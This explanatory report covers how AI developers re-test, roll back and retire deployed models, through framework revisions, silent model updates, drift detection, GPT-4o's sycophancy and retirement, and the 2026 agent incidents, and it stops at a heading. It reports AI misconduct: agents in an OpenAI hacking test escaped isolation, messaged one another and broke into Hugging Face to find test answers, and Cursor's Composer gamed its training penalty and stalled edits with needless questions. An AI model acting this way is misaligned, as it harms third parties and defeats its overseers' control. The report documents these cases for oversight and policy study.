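Outside review could make up for some of this vagueness. Version 3.4 requires it only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it. METR has nevertheless reviewed parts of both reports. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated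 research was very low.

In October 2026, METR reviewed the second report's case on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

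This review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

METR's reason for agreeing affects how often re-testing is needed. Better elicitation can undermine an argument that a model is safe because it can't do much, so that argument needs checking more often than one based on strong safeguards.

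A third review had much better access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards if it could not show that a model was well below a threshold. Anthropic made that judgment itself, so a critical review would not have forced it to act. Version 3.4 requires no specific response when the company cannot show this. Anthropic can publish a report that a reviewer finds inadequate and keep every model in service without breaking the policy.

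### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (second version, April 2025) ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for models that OpenAI has fine-tuned, compressed or distilled (trained on another model's outputs) from a model below its "High" threshold. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compares successive versions of AI companies' safety policies, quotes the footnote containing this exception. The exception is convenient for a company that releases many small variants, but it is risky for a model just under the threshold because light fine-tuning can bring out hidden abilities. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI replaced a commitment to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models with a discretionary clause about third-party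 evaluation. It reclassified Astra in response to new evidence, but had not yet released that model.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a trigger based on ability, with "alert thresholds" set below its critical levels. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one for cyberattacks, and that the company responded by testing more often and bringing forward its safeguards. This makes more sense than a fixed interval, because a model close to a critical level gets tested more often. The rules for models already in use are looser. In version 2.0, the company promised that it "will" update its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, through adversarial testing. In version 3.0, of September 2025, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" after monitoring. Zhu found that version 3.1, of April 2026, strengthened ten commitments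 and weakened six.

### Changes that companies did not announce

Zhu's study covers all twelve developers that published safety frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Its collection, last updated in September 2026, contains no Anthropic policy later than version 3.4. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it, or what had to happen next. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of the change.

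The company had published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs, and these eight contained 392 material changes. By the strict standard, 64% of these changes were silent, meaning that the account did not identify the change and its direction. In about half of those cases the account mentioned the general kind of commitment affected, which leaves 30% of changes with no mention at all. Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If the 173 commitments that companies added are included, weakening accounts for slightly under half of all material changes.

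One of the entries is Anthropic's six-month trigger, in the revision from version 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu first classed the trigger as removed without notice, but after rechecking the coding changed this to "weakened" and "partially announced", because Risk Reports every three to six months are a rough counterpart. Anthropic announced the new schedule but did not mention that it had dropped the fourfold trigger. The revision contained 86 material changes, of which 58 were silent by the strict standard. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for most of its revisions, but not for this one, its largest.

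Other companies have dropped numbers too. The South Korean company Naver used to aim for evaluations every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Its July 2026 framework replaced the quarterly schedule and the sixfold trigger with assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards. Google DeepMind removed "2x" from its description of how much AI would have to speed up AI research to reach a critical level.

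A serious weakness of the study, which Zhu acknowledges, is that Claude models did much of the coding and all of the independent checks, and no human besides Zhu coded the changes. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an announcement was full or partial, and the difference between the 64% and 30% figures depends on that distinction. Zhu also found that weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%), but that difference nearly disappears under the looser standard. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them is more reliable, because it held when other models recoded a sample.

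Zhu wants the law to require companies to list each material change and say whether it makes the framework stricter or looser. California currently requires a company to publish a justification when it materially changes its framework, and under the EU's Code, companies should explain how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either provision with a general explanation that doesn't mention a particular trigger for re-testing.

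## Hosted models that change under the same name

Companies can quietly change a hosted model because customers reach it only through its name. Some names identify a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model, and often include a date, as in gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Others are aliases, which are stable names that the company can point to a new snapshot at any time. An alias saves customers from changing their software for every new version, but they may end up using a different model from the one they tested.

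DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten releases behind the alias deepseek-chat in nineteen months, from a revision of the V2 model in May 2024 to V3.2 in December 2025. Most of the entries describe gains in areas such as coding, maths or writing, and none includes a safety result. In April 2026, DeepSeek pointed the alias at another model and announced that it would discontinue the name in July. It also changed the model behind a newer alias, deepseek-flash, in October, five weeks after the alias launched. The model can change even when the name includes a version number, as it did in September when DeepSeek began sending requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1.

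DeepSeek announced all these changes, so a customer who read the log would have known when to test again. Without an announcement, a customer might miss a large change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

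### What nine companies disclose

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) measured how well outsiders can follow changes to hosted models. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI, that sell access to other developers' models. The 29 questions for the nine companies covered topics such as version names, change logs, notice of retirement and safety reports. One person scored all nine using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then audited the evidence for each score. Where all nine scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for a counterexample.

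The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44%. OpenAI had the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8), though Meta's API was behind a waiting list for part of the study. The total isn't very informative, because a company earns as much for a machine-readable change log as for naming the exact model it tested. The individual answers are more useful:

| What the company does | Companies |
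|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Allows benchmarking under its terms of service | 3 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested for safety | 1 of 9, partly |
| Lets outsiders match the served model to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

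OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers use snapshots with names like gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI did not specify which snapshot produced the scores.

Anthropic came closest to solving this problem. It said it had tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its figures for dangerous abilities were the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest figure is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but it may not describe the released model. Customers also have to trust that Anthropic's API serves the version it tested.

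At least some hosting services let evaluators link their results to a specific version of a model. Replicate, for example, identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so any change produces a different hash. An evaluator who records the hash can later check whether Replicate still offers the same version, provided that Replicate computes the hashes honestly.

The same model can also differ between services. By default, Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI's models with content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Services can also retire a model at different times. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. For one of Cohere's models, the gap was about eleven months. These delays probably did little harm because the models were only being retired. But if a developer withdrew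 a model because it was dangerous, a similar delay would leave it available on other services, so a withdrawal plan has to cover every host.

The scorecard measures disclosure and doesn't show how often companies update their models without announcing it. A company that never changed its models after release could still score badly.

### Three triggers

Laws and company policies often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining how big a change that is. The EU's guidance does include an indicative compute threshold, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own consequence:

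- If a change moves benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed safety test, or introduces a new dangerous ability, the company must fully re-evaluate the model.
- If the model's answers to a large set of prompts drift past a calibrated threshold, the company must update its documents. For example, the model might follow a requested format less often.
- If the company changes a component such as a system prompt, filter, tool, routing rule or computing budget, it must log and disclose the change within a fixed time.

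The component trigger seems the most practical, because a company knows without testing when it has edited a filter. But the proposal's list of components leaves out the weights, so a company might not have to disclose light retraining that stayed under both behavioural thresholds. All three triggers also depend on a change to the deployed system, so, like Anthropic's current policy, they wouldn't cover better agent software released by an outsider.

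One objection is that companies could tune their models to the fixed tests while behaviour got worse elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall accept this, and suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders secret ones, which would reduce the problem without removing it. Another objection is that the thresholds would be arbitrary. They agree that the choice depends on which behaviours people care about, and they expect regulators and companies to negotiate the numbers. They also expect companies to resist the cost, and point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have similar rules. That is some evidence that such rules can work, but hosted models can change every few weeks, much more often than aircraft designs do.

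Terms of service can also prevent outsiders from checking for drift by forbidding testing. Cohere prohibits benchmarking outright. Five other companies restrict the use of their models to build competing products, and these restrictions could plausibly cover benchmarking too. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons.

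Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider. The last two conditions could backfire, since many auditors work for pay, and a provider told of a test beforehand may be able to recognise the tester's requests.

### A worked drift test

Suppose a tester sends a hosted model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses 95% of them. In a later round of 1,000, it refuses 92%. The number of requests it didn't refuse has risen from 50 to 80. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester divides the difference by the amount of random variation to expect:

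z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, p is their average (0.935) and n is the number of prompts in each round. This gives z = 0.03 / 0.011, or about 2.7, which is above the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

If the tester repeats a test at the 5% significance level every day, a model that never changed would cause about 18 false alarms a year. A test at the 0.1% level would cause only about one every three years, but it requires a z of 3.29, so it would miss the fall from 95% to 92%.

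With a larger sample of about 2,800 prompts per round, a test at the 0.1% significance level would detect a fall of this size nine times out of ten. Alternatively, the tester could compare a week of daily rounds before a suspected change with a week after it. If the prompts were fresh each day, z would be about 7, but by then the model would have been refusing less often for a week.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) proposes a test that can run continuously without accumulating false alarms. Tests of this type work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the tester raises the alarm only when the bettor's money reaches 20 times the original stake. If nothing has changed, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, however long the test runs. If the behaviour has changed, the money should eventually reach that level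 under fairly weak assumptions, though small changes may take a while to detect.

If a hosted model starts refusing 30 fewer requests per 1,000, whether the change is enough to justify a full re-evaluation depends on what the model would help people do. No statistical test can settle that.

### Detecting changes from outside

There are much cheaper ways to detect changes. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and checked whether the average log probabilities had shifted. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year.

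Researchers monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as one provider serves it) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They couldn't confirm what had happened. When they asked providers about some early cases, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

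Most APIs don't reveal these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, got around this by finding prompts for which a model's two likeliest first tokens are almost exactly tied. Even at the lowest randomness setting, such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. The method found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints watched for 23 days. Together AI's change log confirmed one of them, in which requests for a Mistral model were redirected to an entirely different model.

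These methods detect that something changed, but not what changed or whether it matters, so they are best used to decide when to run a proper safety test. The first study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. A tester who ran the 1,000-prompt refusal test only after such an alarm would run it about once a year per endpoint and, at the 5% significance level, would expect about one false positive every 20 years.

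However, this approach would miss some important changes. A filter that blocks only dangerous requests doesn't affect the answer to "x", so the test wouldn't detect a company weakening that filter. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest host could also recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the original model.

Even a dated snapshot may not keep behaving the same way. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had one GPT-4.1 snapshot assess the same start-up pitch in September 2025 and again a year later, varying only the founder's name, pronouns and university. The model favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the advantage was about a fifth smaller in the second round. The prompts were identical in both rounds, though the only evidence that the first round used that snapshot is the original program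 code. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar shift in another pinned model, which began refusing two veterinary questions between June and August. The log-probability study found no changes at OpenAI, but its data end in December 2025, so a later change could explain Facchini's result.

OpenAI offered a partial remedy, a "system fingerprint" attached to each answer to identify the set-up that produced it, but now marks the feature as deprecated. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 fingerprints over two months. The same dated GPT-4.1 snapshot returned 163 different fingerprints, and the most common appeared in only 8% of answers. Many of the differences may come from harmless hardware or software changes, but a trigger based on the fingerprint would fire constantly.

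Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger check, in which the company runs the model inside a protected part of the hardware that signs each answer and certifies the exact weights and settings. Any change to the weights or settings would show up in the certificate. But this requires the company's cooperation, and it needs hardware support and a key management system that AI services don't yet have at commercial scale.

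Facchini wants changes to the model, rather than a fixed interval, to trigger new audits. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, but three of the four models Facchini audited in 2025 were unavailable by the same route a year later. The proposal works only if providers announce their changes, and their notice periods range from zero to six months. It would also miss new elicitation methods that reveal more of what an unchanged model can do, so a fixed date for re-testing is still useful for dangerous abilities.

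### Models that keep learning after release

Most deployed models do not learn between updates. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes this to "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning new tasks makes a model worse at old ones. A model that kept learning could forget its safety training in the same way.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, already comes close to continuous learning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company retrains its Composer model on users' reactions to its work. Cursor collects the reactions, adjusts the weights, runs tests to catch any significant decline, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so testing every six months could cover only about one version in 870.

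Composer has learned some unwanted behaviors this way. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking users questions. Cursor caught the second problem through monitoring and has corrected both.

The company should compare each new version with the one that originally passed the safety evaluation, as well as with the previous version, because small declines add up. If each update lowered the refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points, or one extra unrefused request per 1,000, a test of 1,000 requests would not detect the change from one version to the next. But after 30 updates, which Cursor could make in just over six days, the rate would have fallen from 95% to 92%.

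*SafeAnchor* (2026) uses a trigger of this kind. After each round of new training, it measures the refusal rate on 200 harmful prompts and repeats some of the safety training if the rate has fallen below a set fraction of its original value. In the experiments, this happened after three of 15 rounds. But testing 200 prompts can reveal only large declines, since a fall from 95% to 92% would give a z-score of only 1.2.

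The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how a model that learns from user satisfaction could gradually refuse less without any attack, because users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason. The post suggests limits on how far a model can drift before re-evaluation, logs of what it has learned, and continuous certification. It also warns that the model could learn from frequent tests how to pass them. A company could reduce that risk by keeping test conversations out of the training data, though an outside tester would have to trust the company to do so.

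Behaviour can also change while the weights stay fixed if a system keeps memories of earlier conversations. *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends saving versions of these memories, testing after each update and keeping the ability to roll back. Deleting a bad memory is much easier than removing one harmful lesson from the weights, because nobody can yet reliably remove a single lesson. A company can instead restore older weights, but the model loses whatever it has learned since, and the company has to know how far back to go. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that an unsafe update can have no effect until a later task activates it, so the harmful change may be much older than the first sign of trouble.

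## GPT-4o: rolled back, removed, restored and retired

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it soon became the model most people used in ChatGPT. OpenAI changed it several times under the same name. An update in April 2025 made it flatter people so much that OpenAI reversed it within days. OpenAI removed the whole model in August 2025, brought it back, and removed it again in February 2026. People had started to confide in the model and rely on it emotionally, and OpenAI's release tests did not measure how this affected them. None of these events began with a dangerous ability such as hacking.

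### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

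The model generally did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users liked it. No launch test measured sycophancy. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

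Some of the experts who talked to the new version before launch told OpenAI that it "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned more specifically that the model prolonged conversations and praised the user too readily. But people in the A/B test had been more likely to come back each day, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch, which it later described as "the wrong call".

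OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April, and users began complaining at once. One jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the model said the idea had potential. After two days of watching usage and feedback, OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. No preset trigger required OpenAI to act. It acted quickly because the fault was easy to see and funny enough for users to share, which won't be true of most faults.

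The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had this problem, and the March update was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. A company that rolls back a model should test the older version for the same fault, but OpenAI did not yet have a finished test for sycophancy.

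OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and published few details, so outsiders had little chance of catching the problem early. The company has since promised to announce even small updates to ChatGPT's models and to list their known limitations.

### Removed and restored in August

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and withdrew consumers' access to the older models as each account received the new one. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that there was no notice period. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within a day Altman said Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o, and by 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users. He added that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep the model, and would give "plenty of notice" before removing it again.

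It isn't clear how far safety motivated the August removal. The Wall Street Journal, in an article that To Vima republished, says OpenAI tried to remove the model while the media were reporting delusions among users. OpenAI has described the removal as part of the GPT-5 release. If the company did think the model too dangerous for some people, charging for it was a poor safeguard, because it reduced the number of users but kept those attached enough to pay for the model and choose it from a menu.

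In September OpenAI began testing a restriction better suited to the risk. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that when a conversation turned to a sensitive or emotional topic, the system might pass that message to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, then return to the user's chosen model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). This let people keep GPT-4o for most purposes. But the system has to recognise distress before it can switch, and it may miss harm that builds up over weeks of messages that each look harmless.

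### Usage shift as a trigger

A usage shift is a change in who uses a model, or for what, large enough to make the release tests a poor guide to its risks. OpenAI acknowledged such a shift in its review of the April update, saying that people had come to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year earlier.

An early sign came in March 2025, when Altman and other executives received a wave of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. The company's first study of users' emotional wellbeing, conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental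 and social outcomes on average. That doesn't show that heavy use caused harm, since lonely people may use it more.

Heavy use would still have been an easy trigger for re-evaluation, because OpenAI already tracked how often people returned. It could have treated a jump in long daily sessions as a reason to look for harm. Instead, it counted a higher return rate in favour of the April update.

Measuring what people use a model for is harder, because someone has to classify the conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gave the company's first estimates. The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at about that time.

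| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and used them to detect such conversations in real traffic. The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change substantially as its methods improve.

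The biggest difficulty is that these conversations are rare. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million users show signs of suicidal planning. A detector that catches 80% of them finds 800. If it also wrongly flags just 0.07% of everyone else, that adds about 700 people, and the company reports 0.15% when the true share is 0.10%. Nearly half the people flagged would be false alarms. A less sensitive detector would undercount instead. OpenAI accepted some false positives to miss fewer real cases.

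The estimates also can't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people have such symptoms anyway. They aren't specific to GPT-4o's users, because OpenAI analysed the conversations after GPT-5 had become the default. Without a comparable figure from 2024, nobody can tell how much use had changed.

A company that wanted to use such figures as a trigger would have to start measuring at release and repeat the measurement with the same definitions. When it improved the detector, it could run the new version on a stored sample of old conversations so that earlier and later figures stayed comparable. It should track the number of people affected as well as their share of users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in April 2025. If the share showing emotional attachment had stayed at 0.15% from then until October, the number would still have risen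 from 750,000 to 1.2 million.

Once such a trigger is met, the company has to test the model on the new use. OpenAI eventually did this. Clinicians compared answers from an updated GPT-5 and GPT-4o in difficult conversations, and found that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers on severe mental health symptoms, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, but GPT-5 did better in all three areas. Six months after the April update, OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models.

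The results cast doubt on whether the August removal of GPT-4o worked as a safety measure. On OpenAI's automated test of emotional reliance, the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers only 50% of the time, compared with 97% for the October update. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the scores are a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, in August OpenAI moved users who were attached to GPT-4o to a model it had not yet properly tested for emotional reliance.

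### The final removal from ChatGPT

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its reasons were that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had valued in GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

That percentage understates the model's importance. The Journal noted that it could mean hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI also calculated it from all ChatGPT users, although only those paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Most people also rarely change the default. Before GPT-5, only 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day, according to figures from Altman quoted by Willison.

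The Journal also reported a reason OpenAI had not announced. According to people briefed on the decision, officials said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm hard to contain and preferred to move users to safer alternatives.

By then OpenAI faced a growing number of lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son in planning his suicide. Fortune (2025) reported seven more suits in November, which claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions even when they had no history of mental illness. Another, filed in December over a murder and suicide in Connecticut, alleges that the killer was already unstable when he encountered ChatGPT "at the most dangerous possible moment", after the launch of GPT-4o (Fortune, 2025). State governments have since also sued.

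A California judge agreed to coordinate 13 of the private suits the day after OpenAI announced the retirement. Tech Justice Law Project, which brought more than half of them, called the timing "no coincidence" in its *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026). It alleged that OpenAI had known from the start that the model was particularly dangerous and was now trying to limit its liability. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the cases were "incredibly heartbreaking" and that the company was still improving how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress. OpenAI had acknowledged after the Raine suit that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

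### The argument over removing it

The case for removal is that GPT-4o harmed vulnerable people and that safer models were available. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. These counts can't show that GPT-4o was worse than other models, because it was the default in the most popular chatbot for more than a year and would account for most cases on any such list. The clinicians' comparison is better evidence, and a separate comparison by Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems.

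Users who opposed the removal said that the model had helped them and that losing it would do harm. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, feared that removing it could lead to suicides among people who depended on it. More than 20,000 people signed petitions. Emotional attachment was only part of the opposition. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Syracuse University researcher who found clear attachment to the model in about 27% of the #Keep4o posts analyzed.

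Neither side had good evidence about the total effect. Estrella's account and the families' accounts all deserve to be taken seriously, but individual cases can't show which outcome was more common. The timing of the harms favours removal, because keeping the model exposes people to the same risk for as long as it stays, while much of the harm from removing it comes during the transition, which notice and support can ease. The fears of attached users are therefore a stronger argument for a slow, well-supported withdrawal than for keeping the model indefinitely, unless newer models can't give them what they valued.

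This kind of fault is unusually hard to correct because it makes users attached to the model. Patients and doctors also resist losing a familiar treatment, but their loyalty doesn't come from a fault in the treatment. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in November 2025. According to VentureBeat, Roon argued that the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. If Roon is right, users' enthusiasm is poor evidence that such a model is safe, and a company should act before users have had a year to grow attached.

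OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep its users happy. In October 2025, Turley warned staff that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with people, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Withdrawal, retirement and notice

OpenAI's reversal of the April update was a withdrawal, because OpenAI ended access to that version over how it behaved. OpenAI announced the February 2026 removal as a retirement, but if the Journal's sources are right, it was partly a withdrawal. In that case, the concerns behind it also applied to the versions that OpenAI at first left in the API, where another company might have been using one to run a companionship app.

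The notice that OpenAI gave varied widely. The API dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later edition of the same schedule.

| What OpenAI removed or plans to remove | Date | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT (first removal) | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT (final removal) | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest, a chat version in the API | 17 February 2026 | 3 months |
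| The May 2024 snapshot in the API | 23 October 2026 | 6 months |
| The two remaining main snapshots in the API | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

The people most likely to be attached to the model therefore got the shortest notice. Fifteen days is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise of "plenty" of notice. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. Organisations on business and education plans could keep GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks longer than individuals. That exception was reasonable if the danger came mainly from intimate conversations, because few people confide in a customer-service bot.

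OpenAI moved individual users' old conversations to newer models and offered settings for warmth and tone. Its help page, *What to expect when models change*, acknowledged that losing a model could be upsetting and directed people to crisis support. OpenAI advises businesses to send typical requests to both the old and new models and compare the answers, cost and speed before switching. Businesses that fine-tuned GPT-4o will lose their versions along with the original, and from 6 January 2027 they will no longer be able to train replacements through OpenAI's self-service system.

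OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available API models, unless safety or compliance requires less. The last GPT-4o snapshots are getting three months, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no reason. A safety problem specific to GPT-4o seems an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI is shutting down GPT-4.1 on the same day with the same notice.

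## What developers did with their models after the agent incidents of 2026

The complaints about GPT-4o came from its ordinary use, but the incidents in the summer of 2026 happened during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic models acted against real people and organisations while working as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own with software tools. Customers were already using several of these models. The incidents led to new tests, pauses in training and much stricter test environments, but apparently not to restrictions on any released model.

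### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a research prototype it never meant to release. It ran the tests in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet, worked together without permission, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to look for answers to the test. The prototype was responsible for most of this.

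OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call traced the activity to the hacking tests but advised that the tests could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, but the managers in charge of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

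The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face detected, stopped and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the break-in with its own tests. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first signs.

OpenAI then deactivated the prototype and encrypted its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the models it was preparing for release. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the pause lasted two weeks. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

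OpenAI (2026) mentioned no restriction on the public GPT-5.6 Sol in its first announcement or its updates. One of its later tests offers some support for leaving the model on sale. OpenAI found that the rate at which a model tried to compromise the computers around it during the same hacking exercise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt. But businesses that use the model through the API choose their own software and instructions, so they may get less of this protection.

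### Claude Mythos 5 in a government test

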